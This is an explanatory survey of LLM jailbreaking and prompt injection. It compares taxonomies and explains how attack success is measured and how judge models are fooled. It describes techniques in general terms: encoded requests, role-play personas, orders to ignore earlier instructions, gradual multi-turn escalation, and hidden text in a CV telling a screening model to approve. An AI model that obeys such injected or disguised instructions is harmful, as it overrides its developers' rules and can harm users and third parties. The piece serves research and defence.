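# Jailbreaking large language models: attack strategies, cognitive hacking and which tasks are most exposed

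## What counts as jailbreaking a language model?

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model break its developers' rules or abandon the task they gave it. Some rules ban whole kinds of content, such as instructions for making a bomb. Others are narrower, such as a shop's rule that its chatbot discuss only the shop's products. The word comes from mobile phones. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI models, recounts that after Apple released the first iPhone in 2007, owners looked for ways around the company's restrictions so they could install other people's software.

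Researchers don't fully agree on what counts as jailbreaking a language model. Some count only cases where a model produces content that its training should have made it refuse. Others also count cases where a translation program stops translating. The same model can look fairly safe under one definition and highly vulnerable under the other, so the definitions have to come before any figures.

### One stream of text

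*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) defines a prompt as an input that guides the output of a generative model. Someone chatting with a model types the prompt directly. A company that builds an application on top of a model usually writes most of the prompt in advance, as a template with an empty slot. One example in the report is an instruction to classify a tweet as positive or negative, followed by a slot for the tweet. The application inserts each tweet and sends the whole string to the model, without showing the instruction to the tweet's author.

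The model therefore receives everything as what *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes as one continuous stream of tokens. Tokens are the words and fragments of words into which software cuts text before a model processes it. The stream includes the developer's instructions, the user's question, the earlier conversation and any web page that the application has fetched. In modern chat models, special markers called role tags show which text came from the developer, which from the user and which from an outside tool. Each role carries a degree of authority. The developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt") outrank the user's message, and the model should treat a fetched web page as information for its answer, not as instructions.

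Those labels are weaker than they seem. In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. A programmer can set up a database query so that nothing typed into a web form will ever run as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, and an instruction buried in the user's text is the same kind of input as one from the developer.

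### Safety training and refusal

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a dangerous request about as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions and to decline some of them. Training it to decline is called safety training, and an answer that declines is called a refusal. Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper guide from November 2026, traces jailbreaks to the tension between being helpful and refusing.

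Safety training changes the model itself, so its effects persist in every application, while a rule in a system prompt is only more text in the model's input. Willison (2025) gives an example of each in a March 2024 post from *Prompt injection*, a series on his weblog. Meta's Llama 2 strongly resisted harmful requests even without a system prompt, but ChatGPT's image generator depended on a long list of restrictions OpenAI had written into the prompt.

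"The developer" can mean two different parties. One company trains the model and decides what it should refuse in general. Another company, often a much smaller one, gives the model a paragraph of instructions and sells the result as a product, such as a translation app. An attacker can try to get around either company's rules, and much of the disagreement over terminology is about whether both cases should have the same name.

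### Jailbreak and prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that overrides the instructions of the application's developer. Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) use this term and "jailbreak" as synonyms in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*. This choice has some basis, since by their account "prompt injection" first appeared in a few blog posts in 2022, and people on social media soon began using "jailbreak" for the same phenomenon.

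Willison, who coined "prompt injection", thinks it was a mistake to merge the term with "jailbreaking". He counts an attack as prompt injection only if it involves concatenating untrusted text with a developer's trusted prompt. He defines jailbreaking as trying to get past the safety filters built into the model. Schulhoff and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. Their example of jailbreaking contains no developer instructions because the user prompts the model directly. They regard both problems as unsolved and probably impossible to solve completely.

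*SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a survey that catalogues injection attacks, explains why the terms "jailbreak" and "injection" overlap so often. It defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by how it works, so an attack can be both or only one of them. Making a customer-service bot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, since it violates only the shop's own instructions. A role-play trick sent to a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no instructions to override.

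Other writers relate jailbreaking and prompt injection differently. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats them as successive steps of one attack: injection gets the attacker's instructions in front of the model, and jailbreaking then widens what the model will do for the attacker. According to a blog post by the vendor Pillar Security, *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, OWASP's and MITRE's standard reference lists of security threats both list jailbreaking under prompt injection. Sander Schulhoff, lead author of *The Prompt Report*, describes in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* how an argument on X with Willison and others persuaded him that his earlier understanding of the terms was wrong.

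The distinction matters to anyone buying protection. A filter trained on known jailbreaks may stop a request for a napalm recipe, as Willison points out, and still let through a polite sentence asking an email assistant to forward the latest sales figures to a stranger. That sentence is a problem because of who wrote it, even though it contains no forbidden content.

### The translator that answers in Hindi

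Rao and colleagues put their broad definition into a short formula. Take an application that uses a model $M$ for some task $T$. The developer writes a prompt $p$, and everything else that reaches the model is the input $x$. (This is a narrower use of "prompt" than the one in *The Prompt Report*, where the word covers the whole string.) When things go as the developer intended, the output is

$$y_T = M(p.x)$$

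where the dot means that the application joins the two texts end to end. An attacker supplies a malicious text $x_m$ in place of $x$. The model then receives $p.x_m$, and the attack succeeds if the output belongs to some other task $T'$. The prompt $p$ has not changed by a single character, and neither has the model. All the attacker controls is what comes after the dot.

In Rao and colleagues' example, the developer's prompt tells the model to translate English sentences into Spanish, and the input is an English sentence asking for the word "Hello" in Hindi. The correct output is a Spanish translation of that request. If the model responds with a sentence in Hindi, it has followed the input instead of translating it, and Rao and colleagues call it jailbroken even if the Hindi is wrong.

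Under this definition, a model fails when it departs from what the application's developer wanted, whether or not the output is unsafe. The definition also requires an attacker who means to cause the failure, since Rao and colleagues define an attack as malicious and deliberate. A tourist who typed the same sentence out of curiosity would get the same output, but it is unclear whether that would count as an attack.

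### Leaving the task and producing what is forbidden

The Hindi answer is a harmless case of task departure, because the output no longer does the job that the developer set. Another kind of success is forbidden output, which contains content that the model's rules prohibit. This can also be harmless, as when a model trained not to curse produces a swear word, an example that *The Promptware Kill Chain* also uses.

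Formal definitions based on forbidden output are quite different from the formula above. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) starts from a harmful request, $P_{harm}$, that a safety-trained model would normally refuse. The attacker sends a disguised version, $P_j$, instead. A judge then compares the model's response with the original request, because the disguise may have changed the wording beyond recognition. The jailbreak succeeds if the response fulfils the original malicious purpose. This definition doesn't involve a developer's prompt or an assigned task, so Rao's translator would not count as jailbroken just for answering in Hindi.

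*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) adds a control to this second approach. It sends the plain hazardous request first and then the altered one, to test whether the alteration makes the model's behaviour worse. Without the first step, a model that would have answered the plain request anyway might be counted as jailbroken.

Much of the disagreement in the field comes from mixing two kinds of success, making a model leave its task and making it produce forbidden output. Rao and colleagues found that the ranking of four models depended on which kind of success they measured. They had people check a sample of outputs for whether the model had left its task and whether the attacker had achieved the attack's purpose. OPT, an openly released model from Meta, left its task most often, in 58% of cases, but attackers achieved their purpose in only 11%, the lowest rate of the four. For gpt-3.5-turbo,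 the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, the figures were 34% and 18%. The second measure is not quite a measure of forbidden output, because sometimes the attacker only wants to spoil the output. A likely reason for OPT's results is that it had no training in following instructions, and a model that follows instructions badly will fail at both the developer's task and the attacker's.

Defining jailbreaking by forbidden output is difficult because somebody must first decide what is forbidden. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers. The company understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. Willison (2026) collected the statements that followed, including one from Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown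 the government's report. She wrote that Fable had refused to review some faulty code for security problems but had complied when the testers asked it to fix the code, and that the testers then turned the results by hand into scripts for testing the repairs. This could meet the formal definition of a jailbreak, since the model refused a request and then complied after the wording changed. Moussouris denied that anyone had bypassed anything, because repairing code is legitimate defensive work and the model was doing what it should. The two sides largely agreed about what the model had done but differed over whether the first request was harmful at all.

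Partly for these reasons, some in the industry would rather grade jailbreaks than count them. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has published a framework for grading those that bypass cybersecurity safeguards. Kumari reports that the framework scores a successful bypass on what capability the bypass unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easily other people could find and use the technique.

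### Who the attacker is

In the translator example, the attacker is the user. This is usual for a jailbreak in the narrow sense, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes, because the user controls the input and wants something that the model withholds. The developer or the public needs protecting.

The attacker may also be someone who alters what another person sends to the model. Rao and colleagues call this a man-in-the-middle attack, and in some of their experiments they imitated it by placing an innocent input before the malicious text. The user has done nothing wrong and may be the victim. Security researchers more often discuss a related attack, indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker doesn't use the application directly but leaves text where the application will read it. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model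 to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate, and the recruiter's software passes that text to the model.

Prompt injection can happen without an attacker. Willison describes a demonstration chatbot that looked up passages from his software's documentation before answering. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil, because one of the passages was a set of release notes with a sample command that included an instruction to pretend to be one. Willison calls this an accidental prompt injection. Under Rao's definition it was not an attack, since nobody intended harm, even though the output had strayed from the chatbot's task.

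### Classification and generative tasks

The answer to a classification task is a label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a tweet. The answer to a generative task is free text or code. Rao and colleagues tested one classification task (deciding whether a text is hate speech) and three generative tasks (translation, summarization and writing code).

If a hate-speech classifier returns a poem, a few lines of code can detect the error because a poem isn't one of the allowed labels. The same check can't detect a label flip, an attack that makes the answer wrong but keeps it in a valid form. The candidate with the hidden text is attempting a label flip. "Approve" is a valid answer, so the recruiter has no reason to question it.

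Forbidden content, however, cannot fit in a one-word label, so an attacker who wants it from a classifier must first get the model to stop classifying. A model that is translating or summarizing may produce it without leaving its task, since a faithful translation of a prohibited text is still a prohibited text. Whether classification resists attack better than generation can therefore depend on which kind of failure a study counts.

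## What are the main attack strategies?

Researchers have described too many jailbreaks for anyone to test a model against each one. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a survey of attacks on language models, sorts the jailbreaks mentioned in 712 papers into 316 kinds. To make such a list usable, researchers group attacks into a few families. Some group them by the wording of the prompt, while others use the story it tells or the method the attacker used to produce it, so the same attack can fall under different headings.

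### Five levels of language

Rao and colleagues thought most existing classifications were ad hoc. They took their main categories from linguistics instead, because they believed jailbreaks exploit the way language works. They used the linguists' terms by analogy, not strictly.

Orthographic attacks change how the text is written. The attacker might swap letters for similar-looking digits, transliterate the request into another alphabet, or encode it in Base64, a standard way to write any data as ordinary characters. A filter that looks for banned words finds none, but the model can often read the disguised text.

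Lexical attacks depend on particular words or phrases. Rao and colleagues give the example of a string of near-gibberish that Zou and colleagues found by computer search.

Morpho-syntactic attacks exploit sentence structure. Rao and colleagues name only one type, "text completion as instruction", in which the attacker writes the start of a sentence and breaks off. Because the model was first trained to continue text, it finishes the sentence and drops the developer's task.

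Semantic attacks rely mainly on the meaning of the words in the prompt. A direct instruction tells the model to ignore what came before and do something else. "Few-shot hacking" supplies worked examples with wrong answers, such as friendly sentences labeled "negative", so that the model learns the wrong rule. This can make a classifier swap one label for another.

Pragmatic attacks work through context and social convention. Instruction repetition repeats the same request, as if the attacker were pleading. Indirect task deflection hides a harmful task inside another one, such as writing a program that would do the harm. Cognitive hacking invents a situation, often a role or a fiction, in which the unwanted response seems warranted.

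Assigning an attack to a level takes some judgement. Rao and colleagues call an attack semantic only if it works mainly through its meaning. Under a broader definition, an instruction in Base64 could also count as semantic, because it has no effect until the model decodes it and acts on its meaning. They also let one attack carry several labels, which avoids many difficult choices between levels.

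### What the attacker wants

Rao and colleagues label each attack's intent separately from its technique, because attackers can use one technique for several purposes and can choose among several techniques for each purpose. They distinguish three broad intents.

Information leakage means getting a model to reveal text that the user shouldn't see. This is often the developer's hidden prompt, but it can also be private data or copyrighted material. The company Lakera made a game called Gandalf in which players try to extract a password from a model.

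Misaligned content generation covers abusive or fake content and help with causing harm. Performance degradation covers the remaining attacks, in which the attacker only wants the application to do its job badly. A denial-of-service attack makes the model output little or nothing, and "goal hijacking" makes it print a phrase the attacker chose instead of doing its task.

These intents correspond roughly to the two kinds of success, task departure and forbidden output. An attack meant only to degrade performance succeeds if the model leaves its task, while misaligned content generation usually requires forbidden output. An attack can also have a different effect from the one intended. For example, an attempt to extract the hidden prompt may only make the model stop responding.

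*The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) criticizes existing taxonomies for largely describing a prompt's form or origin and neglecting the attacker's goal. Rao and colleagues are a partial exception, but their categories are so coarse that a phishing email and a bomb recipe would both count as misaligned content. *The Art of the Jailbreak* has several models vote on which kind of cyberattack a harmful prompt would support, such as phishing or denial of service. These labels give a security team more information about the damage it might face, but none about how the prompt got past the model's training.

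### Does every attack fit?

Rao and colleagues believe their five levels cover every attack by someone without access to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They don't claim this for the named types, which they collected from attacks in circulation.

The claim is hard to dispute for a single piece of text, because any text has spelling, vocabulary, sentence structure, literal meaning and a context, and an attack made of text has to work through at least one of them. For the same reason, the claim isn't very informative. Even a scheme that has room for every attack can leave people unsure where a given one belongs. Rao and colleagues, for example, put poems under both the orthographic and the pragmatic level when they sorted another team's list of techniques.

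The condition about parameters is odd, because their own example of a lexical attack seems to break it. Zou and colleagues found their string using gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the model's output and can't be calculated without the model's parameters. But once someone has found such a string, anyone can paste it into a chat window, and it may work on other models too. The five levels describe the finished text equally well however it was found.

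The condition does exclude interfering with the model while it generates an answer, for instance by altering its internal activations. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* includes some attacks of this kind but notes that a stricter definition, limited to the model's input, would leave them out.

Attacks that unfold over several messages are a more serious problem. *SoK: Robustness* describes multi-round attacks, in which the attacker gradually steers the model towards a forbidden answer. The attacker might begin with a general question about a subject and then keep asking for a little more detail about the last reply. Each message may look harmless on its own, and the model's earlier answers become part of the context for the next one.

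Someone who labelled the messages in a multi-round attack one at a time could miss the attack. One could call the whole conversation pragmatic because it depends on context, but that category already includes role-play and pleading. The five levels cover multi-round attacks only if "pragmatic" becomes a catch-all.

### Attacks found by machine

Rao and colleagues put together their 55 jailbreaks by hand from social media, videos and earlier research. Software can now do much of this work, but their scheme doesn't record whether software was used.

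*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) divides attacks into token-level and prompt-level. In a typical token-level attack, software adds a string of tokens to a harmful request, then repeatedly replaces some of them and keeps the changes that make a refusal less likely. If it has the model's parameters, it can use gradients to pick promising replacements. The results often look like gibberish because the procedure doesn't favour readable text.

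Prompt-level attacks change the wording or the instructions as a person would, and the resulting text is usually readable. An attacker can also automate these attacks by having a second language model write a prompt, send it to the target and revise it based on the reply. The attacker only needs to be able to send the target messages and doesn't need access to its parameters.

*SoK: Robustness* catalogues 34 published attack methods and sorts them into seven classes:

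- Logprob-based attacks use diagnostic signals from a model, such as gradients or the probabilities of its next tokens, to guide a search.
- LLM-based attacks use another language model to write and refine prompts.
- Template-based attacks start from complete prompts and generate many variants.
- Shuffle-based attacks reorder or break up the text of a request.
- Flaw-based attacks exploit weaknesses of particular models, such as poor handling of some languages.
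- Strategy-based attacks rely on a manipulative device designed by a person, such as a persona or a persuasive argument.
- Multi-round attacks use a conversation.

The logprob-based, strategy-based and LLM-based classes together contain 23 of the 34 methods. Only five methods are multi-round. These counts cover published research and may not reflect how often attackers use each approach.

The catalogue also records what each attack requires and how varied its prompts are. All six LLM-based methods can produce more than 100 variants for a single harmful goal, while six of the nine logprob-based methods produce fewer than ten. Defenders can learn to recognize a few odd strings more easily than a hundred fluent rewordings, so an attack with more varied prompts might be harder to stop even if it succeeds less often.

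These classes are based on different criteria. "LLM-based" describes how the attacker made the prompt, "flaw-based" describes what it exploits, and "multi-round" describes the shape of the conversation. A language model could write a persuasive story and deliver it over five messages, and that attack would meet three of the seven definitions. *SoK: Robustness* classifies such attacks by their dominant mechanism, but it is not obvious how to decide whether the language model's role or the story is dominant.

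### Sorting by the trick

Other schemes classify prompts by the trick they use rather than by their source. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, based their scheme on 78 prompts from a website where people shared jailbreaks for ChatGPT. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an existing guide. They then compared results and revised the categories until they agreed on ten patterns, grouped into three types.

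Pretending changes the setting of a request but keeps its purpose, as when an attacker asks the prohibited question within a role-playing game. Attention shifting also changes the purpose. The attacker asks the model to continue a story or translate a passage, and the model gives the prohibited answer as a by-product. Privilege escalation targets the restrictions themselves, for example with a claim that the model is running in a special mode with no limits.

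Pretending appeared in 97% of the 78 prompts, privilege escalation in 18% and attention shifting in 6%, with some prompts using more than one. Because nearly every prompt involves pretending, the top-level types don't distinguish most of the prompts from one another. None of the ten patterns covers encodings such as Base64, which have their own level in Rao and colleagues' scheme. Liu and colleagues classified prompts that were popular on one website in early 2023, so it would be risky to treat their categories as a complete list of attacks.

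Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, combined these and other schemes into seven families and tested them on new attacks. They recruited 48 students from a master's course at Sapienza University of Rome, who each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students had nine tasks, including getting the model to show gender bias, give harmful information and reveal a secret word.

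This produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, of which 185 (13.6%) ended in a successful attack. The researchers labelled every technique they saw in a conversation, and many conversations therefore count towards more than one row below.

| Family | What the attacker does | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role or an imagined setting | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
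| Goal conflict | Adds a goal that clashes with the model's rules | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries or splits the request inside a complicated task | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Argues, flatters, pleads or threatens | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Plants bad examples or false premises, or escalates gradually | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the text of the request | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
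| Privilege escalation | Claims special authority or a special mode | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Automatic attacks | Reuses strings that earlier studies had found by search | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| No technique | Asks directly | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

"Data poisoning" here means filling the conversation with misleading material, although the term usually refers to tampering with training data. Multi-round attacks fit clearly into this category, but not into the five linguistic levels. Students who relied on gradual escalation alone succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations, well above the overall rate for any family of attacks.

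The rates support only a rough ranking. They come from one small model, and some rest on very few successes, so the gap between encoding (13 successes) and asking directly (7) could easily be chance. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. Getting the model to break an arbitrary restriction in its system prompt had a success rate of 48%, so an attack family could look strong because students often used it on that task. Automatic attacks did best overall, which suggests that testing only human-written prompts may miss some of the most effective attacks.

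Giarrusso and colleagues then checked whether their taxonomy could help detect attacks. They gave GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 successful attacks and asked whether the user was trying to jailbreak the model. GPT-5 recognized 65.9% of the attacks without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it.

All 91 conversations were attacks, so a detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore can't show whether the taxonomy made GPT-5 better at telling attacks from harmless conversations or just more likely to flag any conversation. In a separate test, GPT-5 had to name the techniques that were likely to work. Even with the taxonomy, it found on average only about a quarter of the correct families. This could mean that GPT-5 is poor at the task or that the families are hard to tell apart.

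### The problem with famous attacks

A taxonomy can also determine what goes into a test. MLCommons (2026), an association that runs shared benchmarks for AI systems, presents its new taxonomy as the foundation for more defensible jailbreak testing. In its white paper on an earlier version of the benchmark, MLCommons grouped attacks into template-based, encoding-based and optimization-based types.

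In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) propose a method to replace informal collections of attacks. They argue that these collections contain too many famous attacks, especially role-play templates, and too few obscure ones that work differently. When a model's score improves, it may be unclear whether the model has become safer or the mix of attacks has changed.

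A hypothetical test illustrates how large this effect could be. Suppose the test contains 90 role-play prompts and 10 encoded ones, and a model fails on 40% of the role-play prompts and 80% of the encoded ones, or 44% overall. Its developer then trains it against role-play, which cuts its failure rate on those prompts to 10% and changes nothing else. The overall failure rate drops to 17%, and the model looks much safer. If the test had contained equal numbers of both kinds, the overall rate would have fallen from 60% to 45%.

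The collections above fit the argument that role-play dominates unbalanced samples. Pretending appeared in almost all of Liu and colleagues' prompts. In the Italian challenge, just over half the conversations used impersonation or fiction, although several other families of attack worked about as well. An unbalanced sample is appropriate for both studies because they looked at what people choose to do, but treating such a sample as a general test of safety is a problem.

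Maple and colleagues divide attacks into four branches according to how the attacker manipulates the prompt:

- Perturbation changes the surface of a request but keeps its meaning, for example through misspellings or paraphrases.
- Encoding abuse hides the request in a code, invisible characters or a data format.
- Overt carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules or take on an unrestricted persona.
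- Composition and ordering relies on how the parts of a prompt fit together, such as a harmless introduction before a harmful request, or fragments for the model to reassemble.

They drafted these branches, tested them against attacks from the literature, and revised the categories until every attack in their collection fit exactly one. Giving each attack a single category makes it possible to count attacks and sample evenly across categories. Two people who label the same prompt should also choose the same category, provided the written definitions are clear enough.

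Maple and colleagues include attacks that quickly become prominent in the press or among practitioners, as well as those from their systematic literature search, so publicity can still help an attack get into the test. They document these prominent attacks separately, and balanced sampling should stop a well-known attack from dominating the test.

The taxonomy's larger weakness is its narrow scope. It covers only single messages, which rules out gradual escalation, and it omits attacks that use several languages or reach the model through documents it reads. It also excludes prompts that combine techniques when no single one clearly dominates. Giarrusso and colleagues found that most of their conversations involved several techniques. Those conversations usually ran over multiple turns, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the excluded combinations could be common in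 practice. A good score on a test built on this taxonomy would be little evidence that a model resists those combinations.

### One attack under three schemes

A single message can combine several attack techniques. For example, it might tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions, cast it as a violent character, and stop partway through the character's first line. Rao and colleagues give a similar example.

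The attack message is labelled with three techniques: direct instruction (semantic), cognitive hacking (pragmatic) and text completion as instruction (morpho-syntactic). It is also labelled with two intents, since a successful attack would produce objectionable content and stop the application from doing its job. The labels fully describe what the message contains, but they don't show which part made the attack work. Someone would have to send versions with each part removed in turn to find that out.

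*SoK: Robustness* gives the same message one label, most likely strategy-based, because a person designed the deception. If a language model had written the same words after a series of failed attempts, the label might change to LLM-based, but Rao and colleagues' labels would stay the same. The *SoK: Robustness* label reflects the attacker's resources but doesn't record that the message contains an unfinished sentence.

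Maple and colleagues would probably classify the message under overt carriers, since both the order to disregard instructions and the persona belong there. An annotator who thought the unfinished sentence mattered just as much might decide that no mechanism dominated, and the taxonomy would then exclude the message. *JailBound* (2026), another evaluation scheme, avoids this with a separate category for hybrid attacks. That keeps them in the count, but it also groups combinations that have little in common.

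### Choosing a scheme

| Scheme | Sorts attacks by | Attacks that combine techniques | Attacks over several messages | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Level of language, with intent separate | Several labels | No clear place | How the attacker found the prompt |
| Liu and colleagues | Type of pretext | Several labels | No separate type | Encoded text |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Trick that gets past the safeguards | Several labels | Within data poisoning | Which technique did the work |
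| *SoK: Robustness* | Dominant mechanism, including method of production | One label | A separate class | Secondary techniques |
| Maple and colleagues | How the attacker manipulates a single prompt | One label, or excluded | Excluded | Risks from combinations and conversations |

Maple and colleagues' scheme is the best of the five for comparing models over time, because its fixed categories and balanced sampling make it harder to mistake a change in the test for a change in the model. Giarrusso and colleagues' families are better for reviewing real conversations, because they allow for mixed techniques and gradual escalation. *SoK: Robustness* is more useful for planning defences, since it records whether an attacker needs the model's parameters, repeated access or a second model. Liu and colleagues' three types are easy to remember and give a good picture of what ordinary users were sharing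 in 2023.

Rao and colleagues' scheme is the most useful for comparing tasks, although it is one of the oldest. The other four schemes cover attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and Maple and colleagues explicitly exclude broader manipulation of the model's task. An attack that only makes a hate-speech classifier mislabel text may produce nothing those rules prohibit, but Rao and colleagues' scheme can still record it as performance degradation.

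## How do researchers decide that a jailbreak has succeeded?

Most figures for how well a jailbreak works are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts that count as successful under a stated test. The choice of test can change the rate by tens of percentage points. In the 2024 version of their study, Rao and colleagues applied several tests to the same outputs, so their results directly show how much the test matters.

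### Fifty-five attacks, nine models

Rao and colleagues tailored each of their 55 attacks to one of the four tasks, but not to a particular model. Outsiders usually know what an application does but not which model runs it. Microsoft, for example, did not confirm that its Bing chatbot used GPT-4 until five weeks after people could first try it.

They also gathered 100 ordinary inputs for each task, such as news articles for the summarizer. They paired 37 of the attacks with 100 inputs each, making 3,700 attack prompts, and used the other 18 without varying the input. They tested the prompts on nine models, ranging from small members of OpenAI's GPT-3 family to gpt-3.5-turbo. An attack that works with one news article will probably work with many others, so for comparing kinds of attack, the sample size is effectively closer to 37 than to 3,700.

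The simplest way to check the outputs was a property test, a program that tests whether an output has the form the task requires. An attack counted as successful if the output failed this test. The hate-speech classifier had to return one of its two labels, a translation had to be in the right language, a summary had to contain fewer words than the input, and code had to be syntactically correct.

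It's easy to think of attacks that these programs would miss. An empty reply has fewer words than any article, so it would pass the check even if an attack had made the summarizer return nothing. Rao and colleagues give the example of an attack that tells a code generator to say nothing. The model might respond with a valid line of Python that prints the word "nothing".

Their second method was a model judge, a language model that decides whether an attack succeeded. They gave GPT-4 a few worked examples and asked it whether the model under attack had kept to its task.

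The human check covered a much smaller sample, 800 outputs from four of the models. Two annotators independently labelled each output as misaligned, partly misaligned or not misaligned, and a third settled disagreements. All three were computer science graduate students with training in language processing, so their idea of a translator's job might differ from an ordinary user's.

### Agreement and chance

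Rao and colleagues cross-tabulated the verdicts of the two automatic tests for all nine models.

| | GPT-4: attack failed | GPT-4: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Property test: attack failed | 6,167 | 9,520 |
| Property test: attack succeeded | 3,582 | 14,436 |

The table covers 33,705 outputs. For these same outputs, the attack success rate is 53% according to the property tests and 71% according to GPT-4. The rate is 43% if both methods must classify an output as a success, and 82% if either is enough.

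The two tests gave the same result in 20,603 cases, or 61%, but two tests can often agree by chance. If two people each labeled 90% of outputs as failures at random, they would agree 82% of the time.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here, chance would make both tests report a success in $0.535 \times 0.711$, or 38%, of cases and a failure in $0.465 \times 0.289$, or 13.5%. The expected agreement is therefore 51.5%, and

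$$\kappa = \frac{0.611 - 0.515}{1 - 0.515} \approx 0.20$$

So agreement between the two automatic tests was only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect. The human annotators reached a kappa of 0.6 with one another. Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is, so the two values aren't strictly comparable, but the annotators' standards were clearly more alike than those of the two tests.

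Even the annotators often had trouble judging partial failures, in which a model translated only part of the input, translated it badly, or did some of its task and then did what the attacker wanted. Whether such a response counts as leaving the task depends on how strict the annotator is, so better software won't settle it.

The human labels also suggest that GPT-4 counted too many successes. The annotators found that the four models had left their task in 27% to 58% of cases. If "success" has the same meaning throughout the published tables, GPT-4's counts give success rates of 60% to 90% for the same models. The sample the annotators labelled may have contained a different mix of attacks, which could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

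Rao and colleagues also wrote programs to detect whether an attack had achieved its purpose. One looked for the phrase that an attack had ordered the model to print, another for runs of five words copied from the developer's prompt, and another for an empty reply. On 800 outputs, the programs' verdicts matched people's 58% of the time, a kappa of only about 0.15. People judged that 401 of these attacks, or half, had achieved their purpose, compared with 11% to 20% in the main human evaluation. The two results probably differ because of different samples or different rules for success, and it would be unwise to quote either without saying which evaluation it came from.

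### When the attack fools the judge

A model judge is itself a language model application. Its prompt contains the grading instructions and its input contains the attack it has to grade, so the attack may also work on the judge.

In many cases GPT-4 mistook the attack for the original task. Suppose an attack tells a translation model to print a certain phrase, and the model correctly ignores the instruction and translates the whole message into French. If GPT-4 treats printing the phrase as the original task, it will classify the translation as a departure from the developer's instructions and record a successful jailbreak. Such errors raise the attack success rate by counting resisted attacks as successes.

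The attack also sometimes worked on GPT-4, most often when it used cognitive hacking. Rao and colleagues call the resulting problem the "jailbreak paradox". Researchers need a model that already resists jailbreaks to test reliably whether other models do.

Their two automatic tests make different errors. A program that identifies languages can't be misled by a role-play, and it can detect an English phrase where there should be French. GPT-4 can recognize that a line of code printing "nothing" isn't the program the user requested. Combining the tests might therefore help, but the result would depend heavily on the rule for combining them, since the combined rates above differ so much (43% and 82%).

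The paradox is also easier to avoid for some kinds of success than for others. A judge looking for forbidden output needs only the response and the original harmful request, so it never reads the disguised prompt, although text in the response could still mislead it. Task departure is harder to judge this way. To check whether a French sentence is a faithful translation, for example, a judge must read the input, which contains the attack.

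### A correction that doesn't work

Rao and colleagues tried to use the human labels to correct GPT-4's counts. If GPT-4 called $p$ outputs successes and $q$ outputs failures, their corrected number of successes was

$$p' = p \cdot \text{TPR} + q \cdot \text{FNR}$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of the attempts people judged successful that GPT-4 also judged successful. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share that GPT-4 missed, so the two rates add up to 1.

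This formula uses the TPR where it should use precision. Estimating how many of the $p$ outputs were real successes requires GPT-4's precision, which is the share of its reported successes that were real. The TPR is the share of real successes that GPT-4 reported. A judge that calls every output a success has a perfect TPR, no matter how many of those outputs were failures.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 outputs are real successes. The judge finds 18 of them but also wrongly reports 42 of the 80 failures as successes. It therefore reports $p = 60$ successes and $q = 40$ failures, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1. The formula gives a corrected count of $60 \times 0.9 + 40 \times 0.1 = 58$ successes, but the true count is 20.

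The calculation works with the appropriate probabilities. Of the 60 outputs the judge called successes, 18 really were, so its precision is 0.3. Of the 40 it called failures, 2 were really successes, a rate of 0.05. The total number of real successes is therefore $60 \times 0.3 + 40 \times 0.05 = 20$.

The faulty formula also has a predictable bias. Let $r$ be the share of outputs that the judge called successes and $r'$ the corrected share. Some rearranging gives

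$$r' - \tfrac{1}{2} = \left(r - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(2\,\text{TPR} - 1)$$

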